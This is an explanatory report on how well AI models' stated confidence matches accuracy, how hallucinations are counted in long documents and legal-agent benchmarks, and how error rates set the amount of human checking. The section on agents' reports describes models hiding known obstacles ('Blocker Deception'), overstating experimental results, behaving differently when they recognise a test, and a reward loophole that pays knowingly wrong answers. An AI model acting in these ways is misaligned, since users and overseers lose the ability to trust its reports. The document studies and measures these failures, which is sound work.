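*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports a similar contrast between standard and hard tasks for 12 models. Stated confidence minus accuracy ranged from −3 to 41 percentage points on standard tasks and from 20 to 63 points on hard ones. A user therefore can't assume that "90%" means the same thing on a difficult question as on a routine one. On standard tasks, estimates of success based on expected effort were closer to actual accuracy, on average, than stated confidence was for 10 of the 12 models.

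Newer models are not always better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions were hard to recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter book. Others were practically unknowable, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it.

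ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this at the top of the ranking is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate and its Brier score matched the best to three decimal places. The Brier score also mixes calibration with accuracy and discrimination. A stronger illustration is the human volunteer, who had one minute per question and internet access. The volunteer's accuracy was 70.5%, well below Gemini's 82.7%, but the Brier score was almost the same, at 0.105.

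### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. Models state a confidence with each answer, and these confidences are used to calculate a root-mean-square calibration error. This resembles ECE but squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, models at launch had calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%, which means they were highly confident in answers that were mostly wrong.

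Those launch figures are now mainly of historical interest. On the current leaderboard, the most accurate model gets 54.8% of the questions right and has a calibration error of 39%. The runner-up has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%. The next model, which the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has an accuracy of 46.4% and a calibration error of 51%. These two models are about equally accurate on the test, but the runner-up's stated confidence matches its accuracy much more closely. The same article's figures from May 2026 give calibration errors of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scale Labs lists no calibration error for Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest entries, so anyone choosing a model by this measure would have to test it themselves.

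Part of the measured overconfidence comes from how the test was built, because its creators accepted only questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly. This favors questions that models answer wrongly but with high confidence, so the errors would be lower on a random sample of equally specialized questions.

Some of the answer keys were also wrong. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review every question. They kept 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The table shows how the corrections changed the results on the questions without images.

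| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 40% | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 45% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 56% | 48% | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 73% | 29% | 63% |

GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% on the questions whose text or answer had changed. Many of its apparent confident errors had been correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key. The reviewers used answers from several AI models as supporting evidence, which could have biased the corrections toward answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. Calibration errors on the corrected test were still large, at 32% to 63%.

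### When the wording doesn't match the internal signal

A model might have useful information about its own reliability and fail to put it into words. To measure this, researchers score how decisive each statement sounds and how confident the model is internally, both from 0 to 1, and compare the two:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

*MetaFaith* (2025) illustrates the idea with the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which states one claim plainly and hedges the other. Suppose the wording scores 1.0 for the first claim and 0.5 for the second, while internal confidence is 0.95 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.4, so faithfulness is about 0.78. The larger gap arises because "possibly" understates the model's confidence in the birth year.

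A model that is nearly always confident would score well simply by always sounding certain, so researchers average the score over different levels of internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) explains that an averaged score of 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated, and 1 means that they match perfectly.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied a variant of this measure to the step-by-step reasoning of seven models. They estimated internal confidence in three ways: from the model's hidden activations combined with token probabilities, from token probabilities alone, and from whether the model produced a consistent step when it tried again from the same point. Averaged over five sets of questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored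 0.73, 0.76 and 0.67 on the three versions. The variant covers only the range of confidence a model uses, so 0.5 is not an exact baseline for these scores. Training models to reason did not by itself make their wording more faithful, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed with reasoning models.

These results depend on knowing a model's internal confidence, but the three estimates of it often disagreed about the same text. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70, depending on the method. Similarly, in translation, Marashian and colleagues found that stated and internal confidence were about equally good at locating errors but had little or no correlation with each other. A model may not have one true level of confidence that its words either reveal or hide. If stated and internal confidence are independent, combining them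 might catch more errors than either does alone.

More faithful wording would not necessarily help a checker. QwQ-32B's wording on those exam questions had an average decisiveness of 0.55, below all three estimates of its internal confidence, and only 11% of its final answers were right. Rewriting its reasoning to match its internal confidence would have made the model sound more certain. The confidence scores are for reasoning steps and the accuracy is for final answers, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the example shows why Gani and colleagues treat faithfulness and calibration as separate goals.

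### What training does to calibration

After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and to produce replies that people rate highly. Michael and colleagues suggest that if raters prefer assured answers, this training could teach a model to sound more confident than it should. Terranova and colleagues found mixed effects when they compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The additional training made token probabilities and repeated samples better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worsened their calibration, while it improved the calibration of stated percentages and hedges. The comparison can't isolate the effect of human approval, because developers usually combine training on human ratings with training on example answers.

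Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a right answer earns a reward and a wrong one earns nothing. Like a test that scores only accuracy, this reward favors guessing. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training improves reasoning but makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also found that ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration.

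An obvious remedy is to reward a good Brier score, but doing only that creates a loophole. With honest confidence, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 1 and also when *p* is 0. A model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and saying "0%". Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding the Brier penalty to the usual reward for being right:

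reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The expected reward is then *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². The first term grows with *p*, and the second is smallest when the stated confidence *c* equals *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence. This method improved calibration in their experiments.

Developers can also train a model to lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration, then describes a range of rewards that favor either overconfidence or underconfidence. In its experiments, models tended to develop the bias that their reward favored. A developer whose users would be badly harmed by a missed error could train a model to understate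 its confidence, though this would lead to more unnecessary checks.

Researchers disagree about whether a single reward for both accuracy and calibration is enough. Damani and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their combined reward is both accurate and calibrated. Ma and colleagues argue that during training, the adjustments that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. Both claims can be true, because training may not reach the best possible model. To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues train accuracy and calibration separately. On mathematics and coding problems, their method was about as accurate as the standard one and had the best calibration of the methods they compared.

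## Counting confident errors in long documents and agents' reports

A short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a ten-page memo can contain dozens of statements, most of them right. To measure the errors in a long text, testers split it into claims, find the source for each and judge whether the source supports the claim. They then calculate an error rate per claim or per document.

### Checking a text claim by claim

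One sentence can make several claims. "The museum opened in 1986 and moved to its present building in 2001" makes two, and either could be wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract individual claims from long answers. It tells the tested models to cite sources for their factual claims and grades only the cited ones, so uncited claims don't affect a model's score.

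For each claim, another model searches the web for up to five rounds, stopping when it has enough evidence. In each round it typically opens no more than two web pages and one PDF. A filter keeps the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words, and a judge model reads them and gives a verdict. If the judge model can't reach a verdict, a model that can run its own web searches takes over.

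Reading the full source matters because search-engine snippets can mislead a grader. SAFE, an earlier method that most researchers still use, gives its grader only these snippets. A snippet may omit evidence in a table or footnote, so the grader may reject a true claim. An ambiguous snippet can also appear to confirm a false claim.

The judge in HalluHard checks whether the cited source exists and the citation's details are right, and separately whether the source supports what the model wrote. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a claim correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, but says the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper required answers that would not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have accepted the claim.

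The procedure checks whether a source supports each claim, not whether the claim is true. It therefore counts a true statement as an error if the model cites the wrong paper for it, and passes a false statement that accurately repeats a bad source. It also doesn't separate hedged claims from plain ones. For both reasons, its result only approximates the confident error rate per claim.

### Rates per claim and per document

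Suppose each claim has a chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, and a document contains *n* claims. Then

share of documents with at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per claim, a document with 40 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. The table gives the result for other lengths and rates.

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 40 claims | 200 claims |
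|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | over 99.9% |

An error rate of 1% per claim is realistic for easy material. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models, without web access, had a rate of about 1% on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics. But an organisation that wanted errors in no more than 5% of its 40-claim documents would need a rate of about 0.13%, or one wrong claim in 780.

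But errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads a table may get every figure from it wrong, and a model in a long conversation can build on its own mistakes. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers.

At a given error rate per claim, fewer documents contain errors when the errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 documents contain 40 claims each, and 400 of the claims (1%) are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 331 documents contain at least one. If each misread source produces four wrong claims in the same document, at most 100 documents contain errors. In the most extreme case, all 400 errors are in ten documents, where every claim is wrong. The share of documents with errors can thus range from 1% to 40%, with 40% reached if no two errors share a document. Someone deciding which documents to send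 out needs to know both this share and the error rate per claim.

Clustering also makes spot checks more effective. A reader who checks five random claims in a 40-claim document has a 12.5% chance of finding an error if there is only one, and a 43% chance of finding at least one if there are four. Finding one is a good reason to check the rest.

### HalluHard's results

HalluHard has 950 starting questions: 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. After the model answers, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation, so each conversation has three answers. Fan and colleagues deliberately made the test hard, for example by taking half of the research questions from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

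To limit costs, the team used 100 starting questions in each of the three fields with citations and graded up to five claims per answer. For coding, they judged each response as a whole, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same response. A response failed if it told the user to install a package that doesn't exist, imported something that doesn't exist, or called a function in a way that couldn't work.

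The table gives the results for the two models that the team tested both with and without web search.

| | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, % of claims | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research, % of claims | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical, % of claims | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding, % of responses | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
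| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by almost a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. But with search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal questions, and Opus did slightly worse on coding.

The average is hard to interpret because it combines rates per claim with a rate per response. For Opus with search, the figures for medicine and coding are both about 29%, but the medicine figure counts claims and the coding figure counts responses. In coding, 71% of responses contained no hallucination of the kinds the judge looked for. In a sample of research answers that people graded, each answer contained about 12 claims. If each claim had a 29.6% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 1 or 2 in 100 answers of that length would be free of errors. If the errors were concentrated in fewer answers, more answers would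 be free of errors, but no more than about 70 in 100.

Search eliminated most faulty references, but the cited sources still didn't support many of the claims. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share whose content the source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus. One reason unsupported claims remained is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Opus cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, so part of Opus' advantage may come from its choice of sources.

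Courts have learned to check whether the cases cited in filings exist, because some filings cite invented ones. The same check would have exposed up to 46% of Opus' failed research claims when the model worked without search. With search, it would have exposed at most 24% of Opus' failed claims and at most 12% of GPT-5.2-thinking's. The remaining errors cite real sources, so a reader has to open the source to find them.

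Longer answers can contain more errors even when a smaller share of their claims is wrong. On legal questions, Opus failed on 46.2% of claims at its lowest reasoning setting and 44.8% at its highest. But it made more claims at the highest setting, so the number of failed claims in the sample rose from about 547 to 651. The real increase may be larger, because the team graded no more than five claims per answer. GPT-5.2's failure rate fell further, from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, although it was higher at the medium setting than at the low one.

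In the fields that required citations, the error rate rose with follow-up questions, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models repeating their earlier mistakes. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation. Coding users tend to begin with a broad request and then ask for specific fixes, which give the model fewer chances to make things up.

In a separate test of 350 short questions, models were more likely to abstain when asked about an artwork or paper that didn't exist than when asked about a real but little-known one. The team suggests that an obscure paper leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. A buyer who tests a model by asking about made-up things could therefore think it more reliable than it is.

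HalluHard dates from February 2026, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table. Its questions are also unusually hard, so its rates are a poor guide to how often a routine report is wrong. The split between faulty references and unsupported content is more useful, because it shows which errors are likely to remain once a model can search.

### Legal work with no partial credit

In some kinds of work, one serious error can make a whole document unusable. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) around this idea. An agent gets a fixed set of documents from a client matter and has to find what it needs and produce work that a lawyer could review. LawNext (2026) describes a task about the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The agent has to find the clauses that take effect when the company changes hands, assess the risks and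 write a memo for the deal team and board. The task has 57 grading criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents, and an agent that misses any criterion gets no credit.

A memo can meet all the criteria and still contain something false. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. In the latest version, described on its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* page, graders also check each document against the source documents for hallucinations. A material hallucination, which would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the score for the task to zero. A minor one is a real error but is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, so it doesn't change the score. Harvey had found in earlier studies that hallucinations were a main factor in which outputs legal professionals preferred.

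Three language models grade every document. The score for a task is the share of graders that find every criterion met, or zero if the document contains a material hallucination. If two of the three pass a memo with no material hallucination, it scores 67%. The table shows five of the top 15 entries.

| Model, all at the Max setting | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
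| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other entry in the top 15, but its rate of material hallucinations works out to about 200 over the 120 tasks, compared with about four for OpenAI's Astra for Law. A lawyer who chose Muse Spark based only on the criteria would have far more false statements to find. Claude Fable 5.2 also has a high rate here, although it leads AA-Omniscience on both accuracy and net score, so good recall of facts does not ensure that a model will stick to the documents it was given.

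The best model still scores only about 21%. Hallucinations can account for only a few of the points Astra for Law lost, so nearly all the rest comes from criteria that at least one grader found unmet. Many of these may be omissions. A memo that overlooks an important clause may contain no false sentences, so checking it claim by claim would find no errors.

Failures also seem to cluster in certain tasks. If every task had 57 criteria and Astra for Law failed each one independently 5.6% of the time, it would meet them all in about 4% of tasks. Its actual score is about five times as high. Some tasks may have fewer criteria, which would also raise the score, but clustering probably explains part of the difference.

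Scores from this version are not comparable with those from version 1.0 or with Harvey's own results. Artificial Analysis runs the models with its own software and simpler prompts, and leaves out Harvey's custom tools.

### What agents report about their own work

An agent that edits files or runs experiments usually ends with a report of what it did. That report can be wrong, for example by calling a task complete when one step failed. To check it, a user has to look at the record of the agent's actions or the files it was supposed to produce, because a web search can't verify what the agent did. A user who delegated the task to save time may not look at either.

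Testers can measure this by removing something the model needs and seeing whether it mentions the problem. OpenAI published an early example in August 2025, in its launch post *Introducing GPT-5*. The company took questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, and deleted the images. Its older o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The test is easy to grade because any confident answer about a missing image is misleading, even if the model guesses correctly.

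Those figures are now only of historical interest, but this line of testing continued. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for the deceptive behaviors first discussed in the GPT-5 system card, a document about that model's safety tests, and for two more it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking, including asking for unnecessary confirmation. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI reported a large drop in deception and fewer misleading claims about the model's own abilities than GPT-5.6 Sol had made. It cautioned that its deception measure covered only one aspect of honesty.

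OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception". The summary of the card reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes the omitted obstacles as "known", which suggests that the models had information the reader needed and left it out.

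The rate of errors per claim doesn't measure omissions well. Suppose an agent has to combine sales figures from 12 regional files, can't find one of them, and reports a total without mentioning the missing file. The report might contain ten claims, nine of them true, but the total is wrong and the reader has no reason to doubt it. For agents, a more useful measure is the share of reports that leave out or misstate something the user needed to know.

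OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This is encouraging because adding instructions is much easier than retraining a model. But the honesty of a model's reports may therefore depend on the product it runs in, so a rate measured in one product may not apply in another.

Agents may also look more honest in tests than they are in ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would mention obstacles more often in tests than in real work, though the tests of omissions don't show whether this happened. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and he reads similar scores on them as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

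Agents can also exaggerate what they achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI could tell because it had the human method for comparison. Most people who ask an agent to research something new have no such comparison and would need to examine the experiments themselves. Two models on one task are too few to estimate how often agents exaggerate.

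### When the grader is wrong

Human checking is too slow for thousands of claims. When two postgraduate students graded ten research answers for Fan and colleagues, the work took around ten hours for just over 120 claims, because they had to understand the papers first. AI graders are much cheaper, but they also make mistakes.

HalluHard's judge agreed with the students' joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content before settling their differences, so even careful human grading is imperfect. The ranking of the graders is less certain than it looks, because a commercial model with web search agreed with the students on 84.9% of content, a difference of about four claims out of 120 from HalluHard's judge. The sample covered only research questions, so it doesn't show how well the judge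 handles law or medicine.

An agreement rate doesn't show which way the mistakes go. This matters because the two kinds of mistake have different effects on the measured rate:

measured rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here *e* is the true error rate, *d* is the share of wrong claims that the grader flags, and *f* is the share of good claims that it flags by mistake. Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. On a hard test where 30% of claims are wrong, the measured error rate would be 30.5%, close to the true rate. On an easy test where 1% are wrong, it would be about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate, and only 15% of the flagged claims would be wrong. At that same 1% error rate, the grader would flag something in 91% of documents with 40 claims, although only 33% would contain an error.

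A grader that works well on HalluHard could therefore be useless for finding the last few errors in a good report. As models improve, a growing share of what graders flag will be false alarms unless the graders improve too.

Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. Artificial Analysis averages the verdicts of GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 on its legal benchmark, partly because a model might favor work from its own developer. Artificial Analysis found little sign of such bias. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all three share, such as overlooking the same exception in a contract.

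Developers also find grading problems in their own tests. When GPT-5.2's instant version scored lower than its predecessor on a test of resistance to misuse, OpenAI attributed part of the drop to the grader and the rest to a real decline. That test didn't measure factual accuracy, but a faulty grader can create an apparent change in any benchmark.

Reported rates can also change quickly. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made "fixes" so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance, but it is unclear from this whether the grading or something else had changed. The revision moved Sol's reported rate from about three times Astra's to nearly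 five times.

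## How error rates set the amount of checking

How much an organisation should check depends on more than the error rate. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* (2025), John D. Cook says that anyone deciding whether to use AI for a task has to consider how much harm errors do and how much effort validation takes. Image generation does well on both counts, because a bad image usually does little harm and people can judge it at a glance. A wrong figure in a contract can be expensive and take a long time to find. Checking is worthwhile above a certain error rate, which can be calculated from the harm an error does, the effort of checking and the share of errors that checking catches.

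### The break-even error rate

Suppose a batch of outputs all look alike, so a reader has no reason to doubt one more than another. Let *e* be the share that are wrong, *c* the cost of checking one output, *d* the detection rate and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. A check finds an error with probability *e* × *d*, and each error found avoids a loss of *L*. Checking therefore pays when

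e × d × L > c

which means when *e* is above

break-even error rate = c / (d × L)

Suppose a check takes 6 minutes, checkers catch 80% of errors, and a missed error causes 120 minutes of work later. The break-even error rate is 6 / (0.8 × 120), or 6.25%. If a missed error instead adds 6,000 minutes (100 hours) of work, the break-even rate falls to 0.125%, or one output in 800. The 80% is an assumption, and the next section covers measured detection rates.

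Checking any output in the batch has the same expected benefit, so if checking one is worthwhile, checking all of them is too. Factories have long used this reasoning. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the all-or-none rule from W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. The rule divides the cost of inspecting a part by the cost of repairing the product later to get a break-even defect rate. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit for $0.30, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix after assembly. The break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, so testing them all wasted almost $18 on each 60-circuit television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. The break-even rate was 0.05%, and 0.1% of transactions were wrong, so checking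 every one was worthwhile. Deming's version has no detection rate because it assumes that inspection finds every defect.

Correcting an error takes time even when a checker finds it early. If a correction takes *R* minutes and *L* includes all the loss from a missed error, catching the error saves only *L* − *R*, and the break-even rate becomes *c* / (*d* × (*L* − *R*)). With a 20-minute correction, the 6.25% in the illustration rises to 7.5%, while the 0.125% barely changes. Deming's rule needs no such adjustment, because the company has to replace a bad part whether it finds the defect early or late. An organisation can also avoid the adjustment by counting in *L* only the extra loss from finding an error late.

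The same reasoning shows how thorough a check should be. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. A more thorough check is worthwhile only if the extra effort is no more than the loss from a missed error, multiplied by the error rate and by the increase in the share of errors caught. Suppose a 15-minute check catches 95% of errors, compared with 80% for the 6-minute check. If a missed error wastes 120 minutes, the extra 9 minutes are worthwhile only above an error rate of 50%, but if it wastes 6,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 1%. For agents, the rule includes a further factor because an agent can spoil good inputs. If most errors arise in the agent's own step, even a perfect check of its inputs helps little.

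### A less accurate model that needs less checking

The next example compares two invented models, using the 6-minute check, the 80% detection rate and the 120-minute loss. Model A is right 93% of the time, and none of its outputs are marked as uncertain. Out of 1,000 outputs, 70 are wrong. This 7% error rate is above the break-even rate of 6.25%, so people should check all 1,000 outputs, which takes 6,000 minutes.

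Model B is right only 90% of the time, but it flags 150 outputs as doubtful, and these contain 80 of its 100 errors. More than half of the flagged outputs are wrong, so they are worth checking. Checking them takes 900 minutes. The other 850 outputs contain 20 errors, a rate of 2.4%, which is below break-even, so people can accept them unchecked. Model B makes more errors than Model A but needs 85% less checking.

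Model B takes less checking time but lets through 36 errors, compared with 14 for Model A. The 36 include all 20 unflagged errors, plus 16 flagged ones that the checkers miss. The table adds the losses from the errors each model lets through to its checking time.

| | Checking, minutes | Errors let through | Total cost if a missed error costs 120 minutes | Total cost if it costs 6,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
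| A, check everything | 6,000 | 14 | 7,680 | 90,000 |
| A, check nothing | 0 | 70 | 8,400 | 420,000 |
| B, check flagged outputs | 900 | 36 | 5,220 | 216,900 |
| B, check everything | 6,000 | 20 | 8,400 | 126,000 |

With a 120-minute loss, Model B takes less time overall despite its extra errors. Checking its other 850 outputs would take 5,100 minutes and avoid only 1,920 minutes of losses. *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025) reports a similar result from simulations of complex tasks, where combining people with machines could do worse than using either alone when the performance gain did not cover the added cost.

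If a missed error loses 6,000 minutes, Model A is the better choice. The error rate in Model B's unflagged outputs is then far above the break-even rate of 0.125%, so people have to check everything from either model, and A starts with fewer errors. If the other numbers stay the same, B takes less total time only when a missed error loses between about 26 and 232 minutes. Below that range, using A and checking nothing takes the least total time. A later section covers how a model's developer or user should decide which outputs to flag.

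In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured a trade-off between accuracy and checking on six document tasks typical of financial firms, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling accounts. Four models did each task in several configurations. They were right 96.2% of the time with plain instructions and 94.8% when they also had to cite sources, state their confidence and decline questions that the document couldn't answer. To leave no more than 1% of outputs wrong, a reviewer starting with the least confident outputs would have to check 49% of them if the models stated their confidence and 100% if they didn't. Ahuja set the confidence cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, where the remaining errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the models check their own work reduced the share to be checked to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long as the plain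 version, and the 1% limit held in only 16 of 20 configurations.

The 100% figure exaggerates the difference. Reviewers without a confidence signal could still skip outputs at random, although Ahuja reasons that they have no basis for checking less than everything. Since 3.8% of the plain outputs were wrong overall, checking a random 74% would leave about 1% wrong, assuming that reviewers caught every error they saw. In one of the six tasks, extracting fixed fields, the plain configuration made no errors, so reviewers who knew its record could have skipped most of that work. Stated confidence still reduced the load considerably, even though it was only modestly better than chance at separating right outputs from wrong ones (AUROC 0.63).

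### Why the load falls in steps

When outputs look alike, a lower error rate may not reduce checking. If the break-even rate is 6.25%, cutting the error rate from 10% to 7% leaves the amount of checking unchanged, but cutting it to 6% removes the checking entirely. An organisation with several kinds of work passes several such thresholds as its error rate falls. In the next illustration, 1,000 outputs are split equally among four kinds of work, in which a missed error takes up 60, 120, 600 or 6,000 minutes. The break-even rates are 12.5%, 6.25%, 1.25% and 0.125% respectively.

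| Error rate | Checking, minutes | Minutes of checking per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6,000 | 50 |
| 10% | 4,500 | 75 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 150 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 750 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 7,500, if anyone checked |

The last column is *c* / (*e* × *d*). Finding one error takes 75 minutes when 10% of outputs are wrong and 750 minutes when 1% are, because checkers have to read more correct outputs for each error they find. At the break-even rate, finding an error takes as much time as missing one would waste. Spending 750 minutes to find an error is worthwhile if missing it would waste 6,000 minutes, but not if missing it would waste 120.

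When a model's error rate is near the break-even rate, a small change can decide whether to check every output or none. Model A's 7% error rate justifies checking everything when the break-even rate is 6.25%, but including a 20-minute correction raises the break-even rate to 7.5%, and checking is no longer justified. The checker's skill has a similar effect. Someone who catches 80% of errors should check all of Model A's outputs, while someone who catches 70% has a break-even rate of 7.1% and should check none.

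Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove that such jumps are a general feature of this kind of decision. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI tool and verify the result, or give it to the tool without verifying. Tiny differences in skill can change which option is best for the worker. That option may also be bad for the employer, because the two face different losses. Suppose the loss from a missed error is equivalent to 120 minutes for the worker and 6,000 for the firm. At an error rate of 2%, even a careful worker who trusts the tool no more than it deserves has good reason not to check anything, while the firm would want every output checked.

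The load can also fall gradually if checkers vary how long they spend on each output. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time needed to find an error that is there. The best checking time is then

V = k × ln(e / break-even rate), with a break-even rate of k / (L − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if missed, so the break-even error rate is about 0.85%. As long as the rate stays above that, each tenfold reduction saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per output. Going from 10% wrong to 1% saves as much time as going from 50% to 5%.

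Under the assumed search formula, the share of finished work containing an error stays at 0.85% whatever the AI's error rate, until that rate falls below 0.85%. Checkers respond to a better AI by checking less, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. With other formulas, Lijo found that the share varied with the AI's error rate.

Lijo tested these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so checking all nine figures would save time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) had an error. When Lijo told the reviewer that 2% of drafts had an error, it checked nothing in three-quarters of cases. At 5% it checked every figure in 54% of cases, and at 10% and above it always checked every figure. The reviewer almost never checked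 only some of the figures, although in another part of the experiment a single lookup caught 32% of planted errors in a ninth of the time a full check takes.

The experiment also shows that a checker given too low an error rate can check too little. In one set of 40 drafts, 30% contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups for 29 of the drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Based on the time values in its instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of losses. This is not direct evidence about people, who rarely receive such values in writing.

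### Paying people to look for rare errors

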